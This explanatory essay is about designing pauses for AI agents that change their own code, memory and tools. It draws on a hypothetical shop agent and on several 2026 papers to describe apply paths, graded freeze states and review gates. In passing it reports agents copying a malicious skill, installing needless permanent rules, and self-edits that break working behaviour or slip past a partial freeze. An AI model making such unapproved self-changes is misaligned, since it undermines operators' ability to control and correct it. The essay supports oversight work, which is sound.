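# Pause modes for AI systems that change themselves

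## Systems that change themselves, and the steps a pause can stop

In an AI agent, a language model picks the next action, such as sending a message or editing a file, and ordinary software carries it out. In most agents, people write and revise that software. A self-changing system does some of the revising itself. It writes changes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and can put them into use. A pause is a reversible state in which such a system applies no changes to itself, though its other work may continue. What a pause has to stop depends on what the system can change and on the steps between proposing a change and running it.

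A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle orders. The agent checks stock, answers customers, issues small refunds and passes odd cases to staff. Version 41 of the agent is running, and it has just proposed version 42, meaning that it has written the new version but nobody has put it into use yet. Refunds had been failing because the payment provider sometimes takes too long to respond, so version 42 has a refund tool that tries again after ten seconds. This sensible-looking change could pay some customers twice if the provider made the first payment but the confirmation went missing.

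### What the system can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around the model, divided into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Other writers call the scaffold a harness. The pair leaves out whatever the agent drops when a task ends, such as a half-finished plan for one order, so on this account a change to the agent outlasts the task that produced it.

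Instructions are the easiest part to change because they are text that the model reads before it starts work. The shop's agent might raise the order value above which it asks a person to check. Memory holds notes that the agent saves from one task to the next, such as a note that a certain customer wants everything sent to a warehouse. Tools are functions that the model can call, and an agent that writes code can rewrite the refund tool or add a new tool that nobody at the shop asked for.

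Code, in the narrower sense of control logic, determines how the other parts work together: what goes into the model's input, when the agent retries, and when it gives up. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness, one of which covers permissions, approvals and logs. A system with write access to its whole harness can therefore edit the mechanisms a pause depends on.

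The choice of underlying model is easy to overlook because it may be only one line in a settings file. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a self-changing coding agent of the same name, treats this choice as a risk in its own right. An agent that switches to another provider's model can become more capable, refuse different requests, become easier to mislead with planted text and cost orders of magnitude more to run, while its users see the same interface. The paper therefore classes the switch as an audited configuration change.

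Changing the weights means training the model further, which is slower and more expensive than editing the scaffold, and harder to undo selectively. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that restoring an earlier copy of the weights discards every later change, good and bad, whereas an operator can often trace one harmful memory and delete it. Of the 14 products they catalogue, eleven change memory, skills (stored procedures that the agent can reuse) or similar material, three change the harness, and none is documented as updating a deployed model's weights from a customer's own work.

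A pause in a current product mostly concerns text files and program code. This helps operators, who can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. Changes to these files also take little effort, so they happen often. Their effects vary in scope. Zhou and colleagues observe that a misleading memory may affect the tasks that retrieve it, while a changed rule about when to stop or what to check may affect every task.

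### From observation to a new running version

Wei and colleagues divide an update into diagnosis, proposal, assessment and admission. If no change is admitted, the current version stays. Zhou and colleagues distinguish when an agent observes something, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it. Combining the two accounts, and treating approval and application as separate steps, gives a seven-step loop.

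| Step | In the order-handling agent | Effect of a pause that cuts in before this step |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Logs record refunds that failed when the provider did not answer | The record stops growing, which also blinds the staff |
| Diagnose | The model reads the logs and blames the lack of a second attempt | Logs continue, but the system looks for no faults in itself |
| Write a proposal | The model writes version 42 | No new candidate versions appear |
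| Test | A test program runs version 42 on old orders with a dummy payment provider | Version 42 exists as an untried file |
| Approve | A member of staff or an automatic check accepts version 42 | Version 42 waits in a queue |
| Apply | A deployment program installs version 42 and restarts the agent | Version 41 stays in use even if somebody has approved version 42 |
| Run on the result | Version 42 handles the next order, and its logs start the next round | The new version is in place but handles no orders; the operator must put version 41 back or leave the service down |

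Every pause must block the application step. An operator can let the earlier steps continue, and has good reason to, because a proposal sitting in a file harms nobody and the staff may learn something useful from it. However, some real systems merge steps that the table separates.

Testing a change can put it into force before it is accepted. If the shop tested version 42 on even a few real orders, it would already have applied it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes new rules for itself and an outside gate decides which of them persist. If suitable recordings of past sessions exist, the gate replays them with the new rule in force and compares the scores. Otherwise, it puts the rule into force and monitors the next three sessions. A freeze that blocked only the final acceptance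 would leave that rule in force during live work.

Some systems apply changes without approval. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI waits for a person to agree before applying the memories and skills it extracts, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes its project memory directly, and users can inspect and edit it afterwards. When a system writes changes directly, writing a change also applies it, so a pause has to block the write itself.

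The loop can also turn many times within one task. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, describe a system whose agent edits its own harness in the middle of a job and then asks a separate program, the guardian, to activate the result. The agent cannot edit the guardian. Their rule for replacement is short:

π(t+1) = π′ if G(s(t), π′) = 1, and π(t+1) = π(t) otherwise.

Here π is the harness code in use, π′ the candidate, s the state of the system and G the guardian's verdict. With the default guardian, G equals 1 when the candidate builds without error. This is a weak check, which version 42 would pass despite its double refunds. But the rule is an obvious place for a pause. If an operator can make G return 0 for every request, the code in use never changes, whatever the agent writes.

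The code is only part of the agent, though. Exo keeps memory and skills in a separate store, which the agent can update without requesting a replacement from the guardian. A freeze at the guardian would stop changes to the code but not to that store. A route by which a change reaches the running system is called an apply path. Exo has at least two, and anyone who designs a pause has to find them all.

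### Ouroboros and its Hope deployment

Research prototypes of the loop are slightly older than the products. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits its own code and tests each new version on coding benchmarks, with the model's weights frozen. Ouroboros is more useful for thinking about pauses, because one deployment, named Hope, has been changing itself since February 2026 while dealing with the public.

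Its design has two parts. A launcher and supervisor, which are outside the code that the agent may edit, start the agent, monitor its processes and can stop it. Everything else is in a repository that keeps every past version of every file, including the main task loop, tools, prompts, memory handling, user interfaces and the logic for reviewing changes. Extra guards protect the files that govern the agent, and the owner can select a runtime mode that blocks edits to the repository.

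A change takes effect as a commit, a recorded set of edits. The system first runs fixed checks and computes a fingerprint of the proposed edits. A panel of language models then reviews them. Before committing, the system checks the fingerprint again and aborts if the edits changed during the review. Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent.

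Improvement can start in two ways. In what the developers call free evolution, the agent's task is to improve the system. The agent inspects its current state, picks a change and makes it. Finishing that task can schedule another of the same kind, so the cycle has no natural end. In experience-driven evolution, the agent finds a fault during ordinary work, records it with a proposed repair, and may then open a maintenance task. A pause has to cover both, because clearing the schedule of improvement tasks would not stop a repair that begins with a customer's complaint.

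Hope, the longest-running publicly documented deployment of Ouroboros, has changed itself in response to a fault that users noticed and another that came to light without them. It talks with people through web chat, voice, email and four other channels. Users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent traced the path that produced the duplicates and added a guard against it. In the other case, long self-reviews kept aborting as if the model were unavailable. The agent found that the review material had grown past the model's input limit, so it replaced the code that assembled the material with a version that ranks files by how many connections they have to other files.

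By 6 August 2026, Hope had run for 161 days and modified itself in 1,085 commits, or nearly seven a day. The agent wrote 94.2% of its commits. Razzhigaev and colleagues also count 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and give a block rate of 63.5% for recent attempts only. Over the same period, Hope handled 222,474 public messages from about 3,600 people.

These are the developers' own counts for successive versions of one system, with no unchanged copy for comparison, so they don't show whether Hope was better after its thousandth commit than after its hundredth. They do show that Hope changed seven times a day. In a code base of some 176,000 lines, that is more than a small team could study closely alongside its other duties. Shutting down the whole system to pause these changes would cut off everyone talking to it.

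### Why an operator would stop the changes and keep the service

Suppose the shop's accountant finds that several customers have received two refunds for one order, and that this began under version 41 or earlier. If version 42 goes live that afternoon with its new refund tool, before the staff have found the cause, the fault may disappear, get worse or change, and the staff will be investigating a version that is no longer running. Shutting the agent down would preserve the evidence but leave the day's orders unanswered. Freezing the agent at version 41 lets it keep handling orders while the staff investigate.

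Ouroboros had a milder form of the same need. It ran its benchmarks with self-change switched off, because a score means little if the system changes during the test.

Changes are also a common source of faults. *My notes on the SRE book*, Ilmo's summary of Google's handbook on keeping large services running, gives the company's finding that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. That figure is second-hand and concerns ordinary software. The evidence on self-written changes is more direct. In experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, the gate rejected 383 proposed rules after replaying recorded sessions, and 211 of those (55%) had improved the fault they addressed but damaged something that used to work. The 55% is a share of the rejected rules, not of everything the agents wrote. It still shows that fixing a problem is weak grounds for letting a change in, especially during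 an incident, when people are eager to accept a fix.

Some faults spread through the changes a system makes to itself. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which an agent retrieved a malicious skill and copied it into skills it wrote later, so deleting the original did not remove the harm. Another study they cite found that, in 15 of 60 runs, a system installed a permanent rule against a failure that had never occurred. When a fault spreads this way, every further round of the loop gives the staff more to clean up. Worse, if an agent repairs itself with the same code that it edits, one faulty edit can disable both the agent and its means of repair, a problem Krentsel and colleagues call fate-sharing.

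A permanent freeze still has drawbacks. Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without their gated self-change in 16 matched pairs. The changing agent completed more of its tasks in every pair, although the gain was statistically significant in only two. Krentsel and colleagues report that self-editing cut the cost of running the model by 35–61% on two test suites, with comparable correctness. An operator who freezes the system gives up such gains and keeps the known faults for as long as the freeze lasts. At the shop, refunds will keep failing whenever the payment provider is slow, and somebody will have to issue them by hand.

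## What counts as a change, and the states between normal running and off

The shop's agent can still change its behavior during the freeze, even if version 42 stays out of use and the agent's code stays the same. Suppose the agent can still write to its memory, and on the second afternoon it saves a note to resend a refund if the payment provider does not answer. The agent reads its memory before each order, so from then on it retries refunds much as version 42 would have, and it may pay some customers twice.

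A freeze therefore needs a definition of change that does not depend on the kind of file. A change is any lasting alteration to what determines the system's later behaviour. An alteration is lasting if it outlasts the task that produced it, so the note about refunds counts but a half-written reply to a customer does not.

The definition also covers changes that people make, such as a staff member correcting the refund tool by hand. A freeze still allows these, because it forbids only the changes that the system makes to itself.

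### How behaviour shifts while the code stays fixed

Tests of agents that learn from experience give some idea of how much can shift under fixed code. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built sequences of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and database queries. They wanted to know whether a system does better on later problems because of what it met in earlier ones, so they distinguish two ways of running it:

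Stateless: response(t) = π(x(t))

Stateful: response(t) = π(x(t), H(t−1))

Here x(t) is the current problem, H(t−1) is the record of earlier problems and rewards, and π is the rule that turns these into a response. The rule is the same in both lines. A stateful system can still answer the fortieth question differently than it would have at the start, even though its code and weights are unchanged.

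In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with obscure names and inconsistent formats. Electronics prices, for example, are in whole cents, while other product groups use dollars. The agent may make 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries when it starts from nothing and 3 once it has learned the format, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Asawa and colleagues call the difference, 0.6, the gain. They run the same system on the same question with and without its history, so the question's difficulty cancels out.

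Razzhigaev and colleagues ran Ouroboros on this test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They switched off core evolution, their term for the agent's edits to its own implementation, and cleared the conversation after each question, but let the agent's memory persist through each sequence. Ouroboros scored 0.2301. Plain in-context learning, in which the prompt includes the history of earlier questions, scored 0.1960 with the same model. On this scale, 0 is the performance of GPT-5.4 with no history, and 1 is the highest possible reward.

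The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Both systems carried experience forward, one in stored notes and the other in its prompt, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of memory. Measuring that effect would require Ouroboros's gain over its own stateless run, which Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report. Ouroboros's lead is also doubtful. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists in-context learning with Sonnet 4.6 at 0.196, but Asawa and colleagues put the same configuration at 22.3%, give or take 4.1 points, which is nearly level with Ouroboros's 0.2301. The Ouroboros score is its developers' own figure, since the system is not among the 12 on that leaderboard.

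Razzhigaev and colleagues found that, during runs with the code held fixed, memory helped in several domains but failed when the layout of the data changed partway through. Some stored lessons had gone out of date, and the agent sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong domain. Asawa and colleagues saw both benefit and harm in other systems. The largest gain they measured, 25.4%, came from in-context learning with Sonnet 4.6, without any self-editing. But accumulated experience often did harm, because systems generalised from too little or kept information that was no longer true.

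So freezing the code does not stop the system's behaviour from drifting, for better or worse. Even an improvement would be unwelcome to staff tracing the shop's double refunds.

A label such as "evolution off" can hide the difference. In the Ouroboros runs with that label, memory persisted through each sequence on Continual Learning Bench but started empty for every task on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The agent therefore changed between tasks on Continual Learning Bench but not on OSWorld, by the definition above.

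### Hard cases

If memory counts as part of the system, a literal reading of the definition also treats updates to the shop's order records as changes. When the agent refunds order 1187, it records the refund in the shop's ledger, and that entry affects what the agent does if the customer asks again. But a freeze that blocked such entries would be dangerous, because the agent would lose track of refunds it had already paid.

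In the notation from Asawa and colleagues, the ledger can count as part of x, the material of the task at hand, because it belongs to the shop, people designed its fields, and fixed code determines what follows from an entry. The agent's memory belongs to H, the experience it brings to the task. This division holds only while the ledger keeps its form. If the ledger has a free-text box for remarks, the agent could write its advice about retries there and read it later, and the box would work as memory. During a freeze, an operator can name the records the tasks need, limit the agent to their fixed fields, and close every other data store.

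A long conversation can also act as memory, even if nothing is saved to a file. In-context learning works because earlier questions are still in the prompt. A chat about a single order ends when the order is complete, but a conversation that stays open for weeks accumulates experience as any other memory store does. An operator can prevent this by starting each conversation from the same fixed text.

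A log counts as a change only if its contents get back to the agent. In Hope, the public deployment of Ouroboros, messages from every channel enter one ordered log. The software condenses the log into digests, including one for each person, and these shape what the agent knows when it next replies. Someone who tells Hope something on Monday may get a different answer on Tuesday, even if the agent never decided to save a note. The route from the log through the digests to the prompt is therefore an apply path. A freeze has to cut that route but keep the log running, because the staff need it.

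**Scheduled jobs.** Creating a scheduled job counts as a change if the job will outlive any single order, such as one that looks for failed refunds every night and retries them. A reminder to check tomorrow whether order 1187 has arrived doesn't count, because it belongs to an open order and lapses with it. Jobs already on the schedule when the freeze begins are part of the version that the staff froze, and they can run unless their purpose is to alter the system. In Ouroboros, finishing one improvement task can schedule the next, so the schedule may already contain a self-edit that has not yet begun. Blocking only new jobs would let that edit run at its appointed time.

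**Sub-agents.** A sub-agent is a separate run of a model that the main agent starts, with its own instructions, to do part of a job. If the sub-agent stops when the job is done, starting it makes no lasting change to the system. If it keeps running, or if the main agent saves its instructions for reuse, the system has gained a new part.

Sub-agents may also make edits on the main agent's behalf. In Ouroboros, sub-agents that write code work in isolated copies of the repository and cannot commit to the live one. Their edits remain proposals until the parent agent has checked where they came from and whether they touch protected files, and then merged them. By default, the tree of sub-agents goes two levels deep, but the configuration allows up to 500. A freeze must apply at every level. If it blocks the parent's access to memory but a sub-agent has its own access, the sub-agent can keep adding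 notes.

**A model that its provider updates.** Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. If that company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour may change permanently even though every file at the shop stays the same. The system did not make this change, so the freeze strictly still holds, but staff no longer have the fixed version they wanted to investigate. Where the provider offers dated versions of a model, the operator should name one in the settings. Otherwise, staff can only record which model answered and allow for the possibility that it changed.

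Providers can change more than the model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic can temporarily turn this mode off from its own servers, so what the agent may do without asking can change even when nobody has changed anything on the user's computer.

An automatic switch between models is a milder case. In an older version of Ouroboros, Razzhigaev and colleagues included a list of substitute models from several providers, which the software tried when the usual model returned an empty response. Using a substitute for one reply makes no lasting change, since the list stays the same. The staff would still want the log to show which model wrote each reply, because otherwise they could spend hours looking for a code change that hadn't happened.

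### Doing the work and changing the system

A system's permission to do tasks is separate from its permission to change itself, and many controls cover only tasks. The permission modes in Claude Code, for example, set which actions the agent may take in a session without asking. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can learn a good deal from the mode about how closely a person supervises the work, but operators cannot learn from it whether tomorrow's agent will be the same as today's.

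Emergency controls often have the same emphasis. HUMMBL's *Kill Switch*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes four modes for a group of agents: normal operation, a halt of non-essential work, a halt of all actions, and an emergency mode that adds alerts and a snapshot of the system's state. The operator can supply a list of critical tasks that continue when the others stop. There is no separate setting for self-change, so whether it continues during a partial halt depends on that list. If the list includes "maintenance", and that covers the agent's improvement job, the agent will keep changing itself even after it has stopped answering customers.

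An agent can keep changing itself after its tasks stop, and this can be easy to miss. Suppose the shop's staff respond to the double refunds by closing the chat window and the refund queue at five o'clock. The agent takes no more orders and appears to have stopped. At two in the morning, a background job reads the day's logs, finds the refunds that failed, and installs version 42. When the staff reopen the queue, a version they have never seen handles it.

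This could happen in Ouroboros. Hope's background loop can open maintenance or improvement tasks when no person has asked for anything, so the code may be changing even when the chat channel is quiet. The older version had separate commands to stop its evolution mode, to stop the background loop, and to stop everything. An operator who used only one of the first two probably left the other process running. That version also started the background loop whenever the program started, so an operator who had stopped the loop would need to check it again after a restart.

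The older version also had a circuit breaker that paused only self-change, which it called evolution. It triggered when the model returned three empty responses in a row during evolution. An automatic stop like this disrupts little because ordinary work doesn't depend on self-change.

### Five states

An operator who can answer the two questions separately has more options than on and off. The table lists five states and what the system itself may do in each.

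| The system's own operation | Normal running | Limited self-change | Suggest-only | Observe-only | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write memory | Yes | Listed stores only | No | No | No |
| Propose changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes, away from live work | No | No |
| Apply changes | Yes, after the usual checks | Listed parts only | No | No | No |
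| Roll back | Yes | Listed parts only | No | No | No |
| Log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under limited self-change, some changes still go into use, so it is not a pause. The shop might let its agent save delivery preferences and reword its greeting, while people keep control of the refund tool and the approval rules. This suits times when the staff distrust one part of the system but have no reason to suspect the rest. It also requires the most care, because the staff must be right about which parts can affect others. For example, a reworded greeting that promises refunds within the hour could lead to many more requests for the refund tool to handle.

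In suggest-only mode, the system still writes proposals, but only people can apply them. The agent could write version 42, for example, which would stay in a file until a person applied it. In observe-only mode, the system writes no proposals, but logging and outside analysis continue. An operator might choose observe-only mode if they doubt the agent's diagnosis of its own faults, or if the staff have no time to read its suggestions.

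Both pauses stop writes to memory, and customers may notice. An agent that normally remembers customers' preferences will not retain any they mention during the freeze. If a preference matters, staff have to enter it in the customer's account, which counts as shop data. An operator who considers this too great a drawback can leave some memory open to writes, but the system is then in limited self-change, and staff should not treat its behaviour as fixed.

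Rollback is marked "No" in both pauses because restoring an earlier version is also a change. If the agent could restore version 40 by itself, it might bring back a fault that version 41 had fixed. People can still order a rollback. Similarly, a halted system cannot write a log, but the supervisor, which runs separately, can record the halt.

The states follow an ordering rule: each stricter state permits a subset of the system's own operations in the state before it. If P(s) is the set of operations that the system may carry out in state s, then

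P(halted) ⊆ P(observe-only) ⊆ P(suggest-only) ⊆ P(limited self-change) ⊆ P(normal running).

Under this rule, an operator who switches to a stricter state in a hurry never accidentally gives the system a new permission. The rule also settles conflicting orders. If one manager orders suggest-only mode and another orders observe-only mode, the supervisor can choose observe-only, because both orders permit everything that mode allows.

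The rule covers only the system's own operations. People may do more as the system's permissions shrink, and they usually have to, because somebody must take over the repairs. In HUMMBL's product, for example, the emergency mode blocks agents' actions and adds a snapshot and alerts. This fits the ordering if a separate program takes the snapshot, but not if the agents take it themselves, because the strictest mode would then allow them an operation that the milder halt blocks.

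One possible state doesn't fit in the table. A shop could close to customers for an evening and let the agent work on itself. The agent would then apply changes but serve nobody, whereas in suggest-only mode it serves customers but can't apply changes. Neither state is stricter, because each permits something the other forbids. Closing for such an evening is fine if the staff planned it, but the problem at two in the morning was that they thought they had stopped the agent.

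### The three modes of Ouroboros

Light mode, which blocks edits to the Ouroboros repository, is one of three modes the owner can choose. In advanced mode, the agent can make ordinary edits but cannot change the protected files that govern it. In pro mode, it can edit those files too, subject to review. For edits to the repository, the three modes obey the ordering rule because each permits more than the one before.

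Pro mode corresponds roughly to normal running, and advanced mode to limited self-change. Light mode is harder to place because Razzhigaev and colleagues define it only by the repository edits it blocks and do not state whether the agent can still write to its memory. If it can, light mode is another form of limited self-change rather than a pause, and the agent's behaviour may drift as it did on Continual Learning Bench. Ouroboros also keeps a scratchpad and an editable identity profile, which shape how it behaves from one session to the next. An owner who wanted to freeze the agent completely would have to find out whether light mode blocks changes to each of these.

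The context setting makes it harder to rank the modes by strictness. A panel reviews proposed edits in both the low and max context modes, but in max mode a reviewing model also examines them against the whole repository. An agent in pro mode with max context can therefore make more kinds of edit than one in advanced mode with low context, but under heavier review. Which combination is stricter depends on which risk matters more. An operator can avoid having to decide this during an incident by choosing a few combinations in advance and ranking them in a single order.

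Beyond light mode, the next control Razzhigaev and colleagues describe for Hope is the panic command, which ends all its processes. Hope has no documented state in which it keeps talking to people while its memory stays fixed. The OSWorld runs started each task with empty memory, which suggests that the software could support such a state.

### What machinery can and cannot teach

Factories have had graded stops for decades. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories:

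- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control, with the power on, and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

If a category 0 stop cuts power to a robot arm holding a car door and no brake catches the arm, it may drop the door. With a category 1 stop, the arm can come to rest safely before it loses power. With a category 2 stop, it stays in place under power, ready to resume.

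Stopping the shop's agent immediately can also do harm, as with the falling door. If the supervisor ends every process after the agent has sent a payment but before it has recorded it, the ledger will show the refund as unpaid, and somebody may pay it again. A stop modeled on category 1 would let the agent finish its current order before ending the processes. The older version of Ouroboros had both kinds of stop. Its panic command killed the worker processes immediately, while its restart command saved the system's state and then relaunched the program.

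Abrupt and orderly stops can thus lead to the same halted state. The table of states describes what the system may do in each state, and the machinery categories describe how it gets there. An operator has to choose both the state and the way to reach it.

The standard also restricts emergency stops to categories 0 and 1. A machine under a category 2 stop still has power, so it stays still only while its controls work. Similarly, an agent's processes keep running in suggest-only and observe-only modes, and the freeze depends on software that blocks their writes. If staff have reason to think this software has failed, they need the kill switch instead of a pause.

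The comparison fails on the purpose of a pause. All three categories end with the machine at rest. None of them lets a press keep stamping panels while preventing it from redesigning its own die, because a press cannot redesign its die. An operator who thinks of stopping only in terms of motion will look for the point at which the agent stops responding. In a good pause, the agent stops changing itself but keeps answering customers, who cannot see that anything has stopped.

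A machine is also in one place, so cutting its power stops all of it, apart from any remaining momentum or stored pressure. An agent may have sub-agents on other computers and jobs on another company's scheduling service. Ending the main process does not stop these unless the supervisor has a record of them, so the halted state is harder to reach than it sounds. If a sub-agent is still writing to the memory store, the system is not halted, even if the main process has ended.

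A self-changing system restarts from whatever files it last saved, so halting it does not undo a recent change. If version 42, which issues double refunds, went into use a minute before the halt, the restart will bring it back unless somebody restores version 41 first.

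## Suggest-only mode, in which proposals continue and nothing is applied

In suggest-only mode, the shop's agent can write version 42, but only a person can install it. That person may open the file days later, without knowing that a slow payment provider prompted the change. A proposal therefore has to include enough information for someone without that background to decide whether to apply it, and to undo it if applying it was a mistake.

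### What a usable proposal contains

The table shows the six parts of a usable proposal, with invented figures for version 42.

| Part | In the proposal for version 42 | Why the staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | The old and new lines of the refund tool | A summary such as "more reliable refunds" would hide the second payment |
| Version it was written against | Version 41, with a fingerprint of its files | They can check that the same version is still running |
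| Evidence | The 14 failed refunds in last week's log, and the test results | They can check the diagnosis for themselves |
| Expected effect | No more than two failed refunds a week, and no order refunded twice | They can tell afterwards whether the change worked |
| Way back | Reinstall version 41 and list every refund that the new tool sent twice | Reinstalling the old version does not recover any money |
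| Expiry date | Fourteen days after the agent wrote it | The diagnosis may no longer be true |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a set of files, and it changes if anybody edits them.

The entry should state both the expected effect and what must not get worse, which is easy to leave out. If the proposal listed only fewer failed refunds as its expected effect, version 42 would meet that expectation while paying some customers twice.

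Tayebati and colleagues tested a harness that has an outside gate for new rules and keeps a partial record of this kind. For each rule it accepts, the harness stores the case, the measure and the improvement that justified the decision.

### How version 42 goes stale

Suppose the staff freeze the agent on Monday with version 42 in the queue, and on Wednesday they find the cause of the double refunds. When the provider pays but its confirmation goes missing, version 41 lists the refund as failed, and somebody then issues it again by hand. In version 41.1, the staff patch the refund tool to check with the provider whether the payment went through before listing it as failed, which can take thirty seconds.

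If version 42 is a complete copy of the refund tool, installing it would delete Wednesday's patch and restore the old fault. If it is a list of changed lines, and both edits change the same lines, the merging software may reject it. That is the better outcome because someone then has to look at the edits. If the edits change different lines, they may merge without a warning. The merged tool would then send a query about the first payment and, ten seconds later, pay again without waiting for the answer.

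The evidence is also out of date. Some of the 14 refunds logged as failed had reached the customer, and the agent tested version 42 against a version the shop no longer runs.

The supervisor can catch this by comparing fingerprints. If the running version no longer matches the one named in the proposal, the proposal is stale, and the agent has to rewrite it against version 41.1 and repeat the tests. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that Ouroboros applies a similar rule to its own edits, so that every new write invalidates the earlier review. An operator can likewise tie an approval to an exact version.

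This rule creates a lot of work when the queue is long. If ten proposals are all based on version 41, applying one makes the other nine stale, and they must be rechecked. Rechecking only the ones that change the same files as the applied proposal would save work but miss effects between files, such as a new greeting that sends more customers to the refund tool.

### Recommendation modes in existing software

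Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many computers, in units called Pods. Its Vertical Pod Autoscaler add-on measures how much memory and processor time the Pods use and adjusts their allowances. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes the add-on's three components. The recommender analyses usage and calculates new allowances. The updater changes running Pods or evicts them so that replacements start. The admission controller gives the new allowances to Pods as they start.

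With the update mode set to Off, the recommender still analyses usage and stores its figures, but nothing applies them automatically. An administrator can read them and decide what to do.

An operator who disabled only the updater would get a weaker pause. The admission controller would still apply new figures whenever a Pod restarted, so a crash at night could change part of the service. The autoscaler's Initial mode behaves in much the same way. A self-changing agent that loads pending changes at startup would have the same weakness.

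Each recommendation consists of a target, a lower bound and an upper bound, and the administrator can set limits that no recommendation may cross. Most people could check these three numbers in a minute. The recommender also repeats its analysis at intervals and replaces old figures with new ones. A proposed rewrite of a refund tool is harder to check and isn't updated automatically, so it needs the fuller contents listed in the table.

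Oracle's database software has a mode that separates proposing from applying less completely. A database index speeds up searches but slows down writes, because the database has to keep the index up to date. Oracle's automatic indexing creates candidate indexes, tests them on recorded queries and makes the useful ones available to queries. *DBMS_AUTO_INDEX*, the feature's reference manual, describes a report-only mode in which new indexes are invisible, so queries cannot use them.

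The database still builds these indexes. Oracle's *automatic indexing cheat sheet* warns that report-only mode may affect write speed somewhat. If the administrator later switches to the mode that implements changes, the database makes the valid invisible indexes visible without requiring approval for each one. A self-changing system built this way would apply its whole queue when the pause ended. The manual also describes an on-demand function that avoids this. It runs the recorded queries with and without the candidate indexes, and in report-only mode it then drops every index it created and leaves only a report.

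"Off" means different things in the two products. In the autoscaler, it gives a suggest-only mode. In Oracle's indexing, it stops the database from considering new indexes, which is closer to observe-only mode. Existing automatic indexes stay in use, but housekeeping stops, such as dropping unused indexes. An operator has to read the documentation to find out which pause a switch provides.

Oracle's time limits are the closest these products come to an expiry date for proposals. An index that brought no benefit becomes unusable after 24 hours, and the software waits 30 days before testing with the same query again. Both limits apply to candidates the software has already tested. Neither removes a good proposal that nobody has read, so the designer of a suggest-only mode would have to add a rule that does.

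### When a fix damages something else

Oracle's software tests each candidate before recommending it, and a self-changing system can do the same. The usefulness of the result depends on which cases the test includes. Tayebati and colleagues built their gate to check for damage as well as improvement.

It works from recorded sessions, each scored from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and used its tools correctly. When the agent proposes a rule, the gate replays up to three sessions that contained the failure and up to two protected cases, meaning sessions in which something had worked. It admits the rule if both of these conditions hold:

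Δ(i, target) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case i

Δ(i, j) > −0.05 for every replayed case i and every measure j

Here Δ is the new score minus the old one, and the target is the measure the rule is meant to improve. Suppose version 42 raised the completion score for slow refunds from 0.40 to 0.75 but lowered the score for correct payments in an older order from 1.00 to 0.50. The gate would reject it, because no gain can offset a drop of 0.05 or more.

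Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same agent and model on the same tasks in the same order, but only one had the harness. The tasks involved everyday apps, command-line work, and airline and retail dialogues. Across the 16 harness runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate rejected 1,062 of them, or 46%.

Replay decided 803 of these cases, with 420 acceptances and 383 rejections. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) fixed the original failure but damaged something else, and the other 172 did not fix it. A reviewer who checked only the original failure would therefore have seen 631 successful fixes, a third of which did measurable damage elsewhere. In the worst example Tayebati and colleagues give, task completion fell by 0.60.

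These results are a reason not to approve a change based only on evidence from the agent that proposed it. An agent gathers evidence about the failure it is trying to fix, and version 42 does deal with slow refunds. But it causes damage in other cases, which the agent had no reason to examine. Staff, or a program that the agent cannot edit, should supply the cases for comparison.

Some runs had no such comparison. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment for each candidate, so the gate relied on observing later sessions instead. It rejected none of the 70 rules proposed there. The weaker test may not be the only reason, since the tasks also differed, but a test that accepts every rule doesn't help a reviewer.

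Ordinary software can have the same blind spot. Before version 23ai, Oracle's database counted how much an index would speed up queries but not how much it would slow down writes, so some very write-heavy systems could get slower.

The true rate of damage among the proposed rules could be higher or lower than a third. The gate replayed at most two protected cases and did not choose them for relevance, so it must have missed some harm. Agents also vary from run to run, so a small drop may be due to chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result. They also did not run a version that admitted every rule immediately, which would have shown how much trouble the 211 would have caused in use.

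Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In the runs on everyday apps with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness had an advantage of 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks and a deficit of 0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted or crowded the model's input. This decline was not typical, since three of the five configurations that Tayebati and colleagues tracked this way moved in the other direction. Still, staff who approve several proposals should test the combination before they install it.

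### A separate copy for trials

In suggest-only mode, a trial on the live system would break the freeze, because testing a change means running it. The harness puts a candidate rule into force during its trial, just as anyone testing version 42 has to run it. During the trial, the candidate may even be more prominent than the approved rules, because when the agent searches a file of rules, the software shows at most eight approved rules but every candidate in full.

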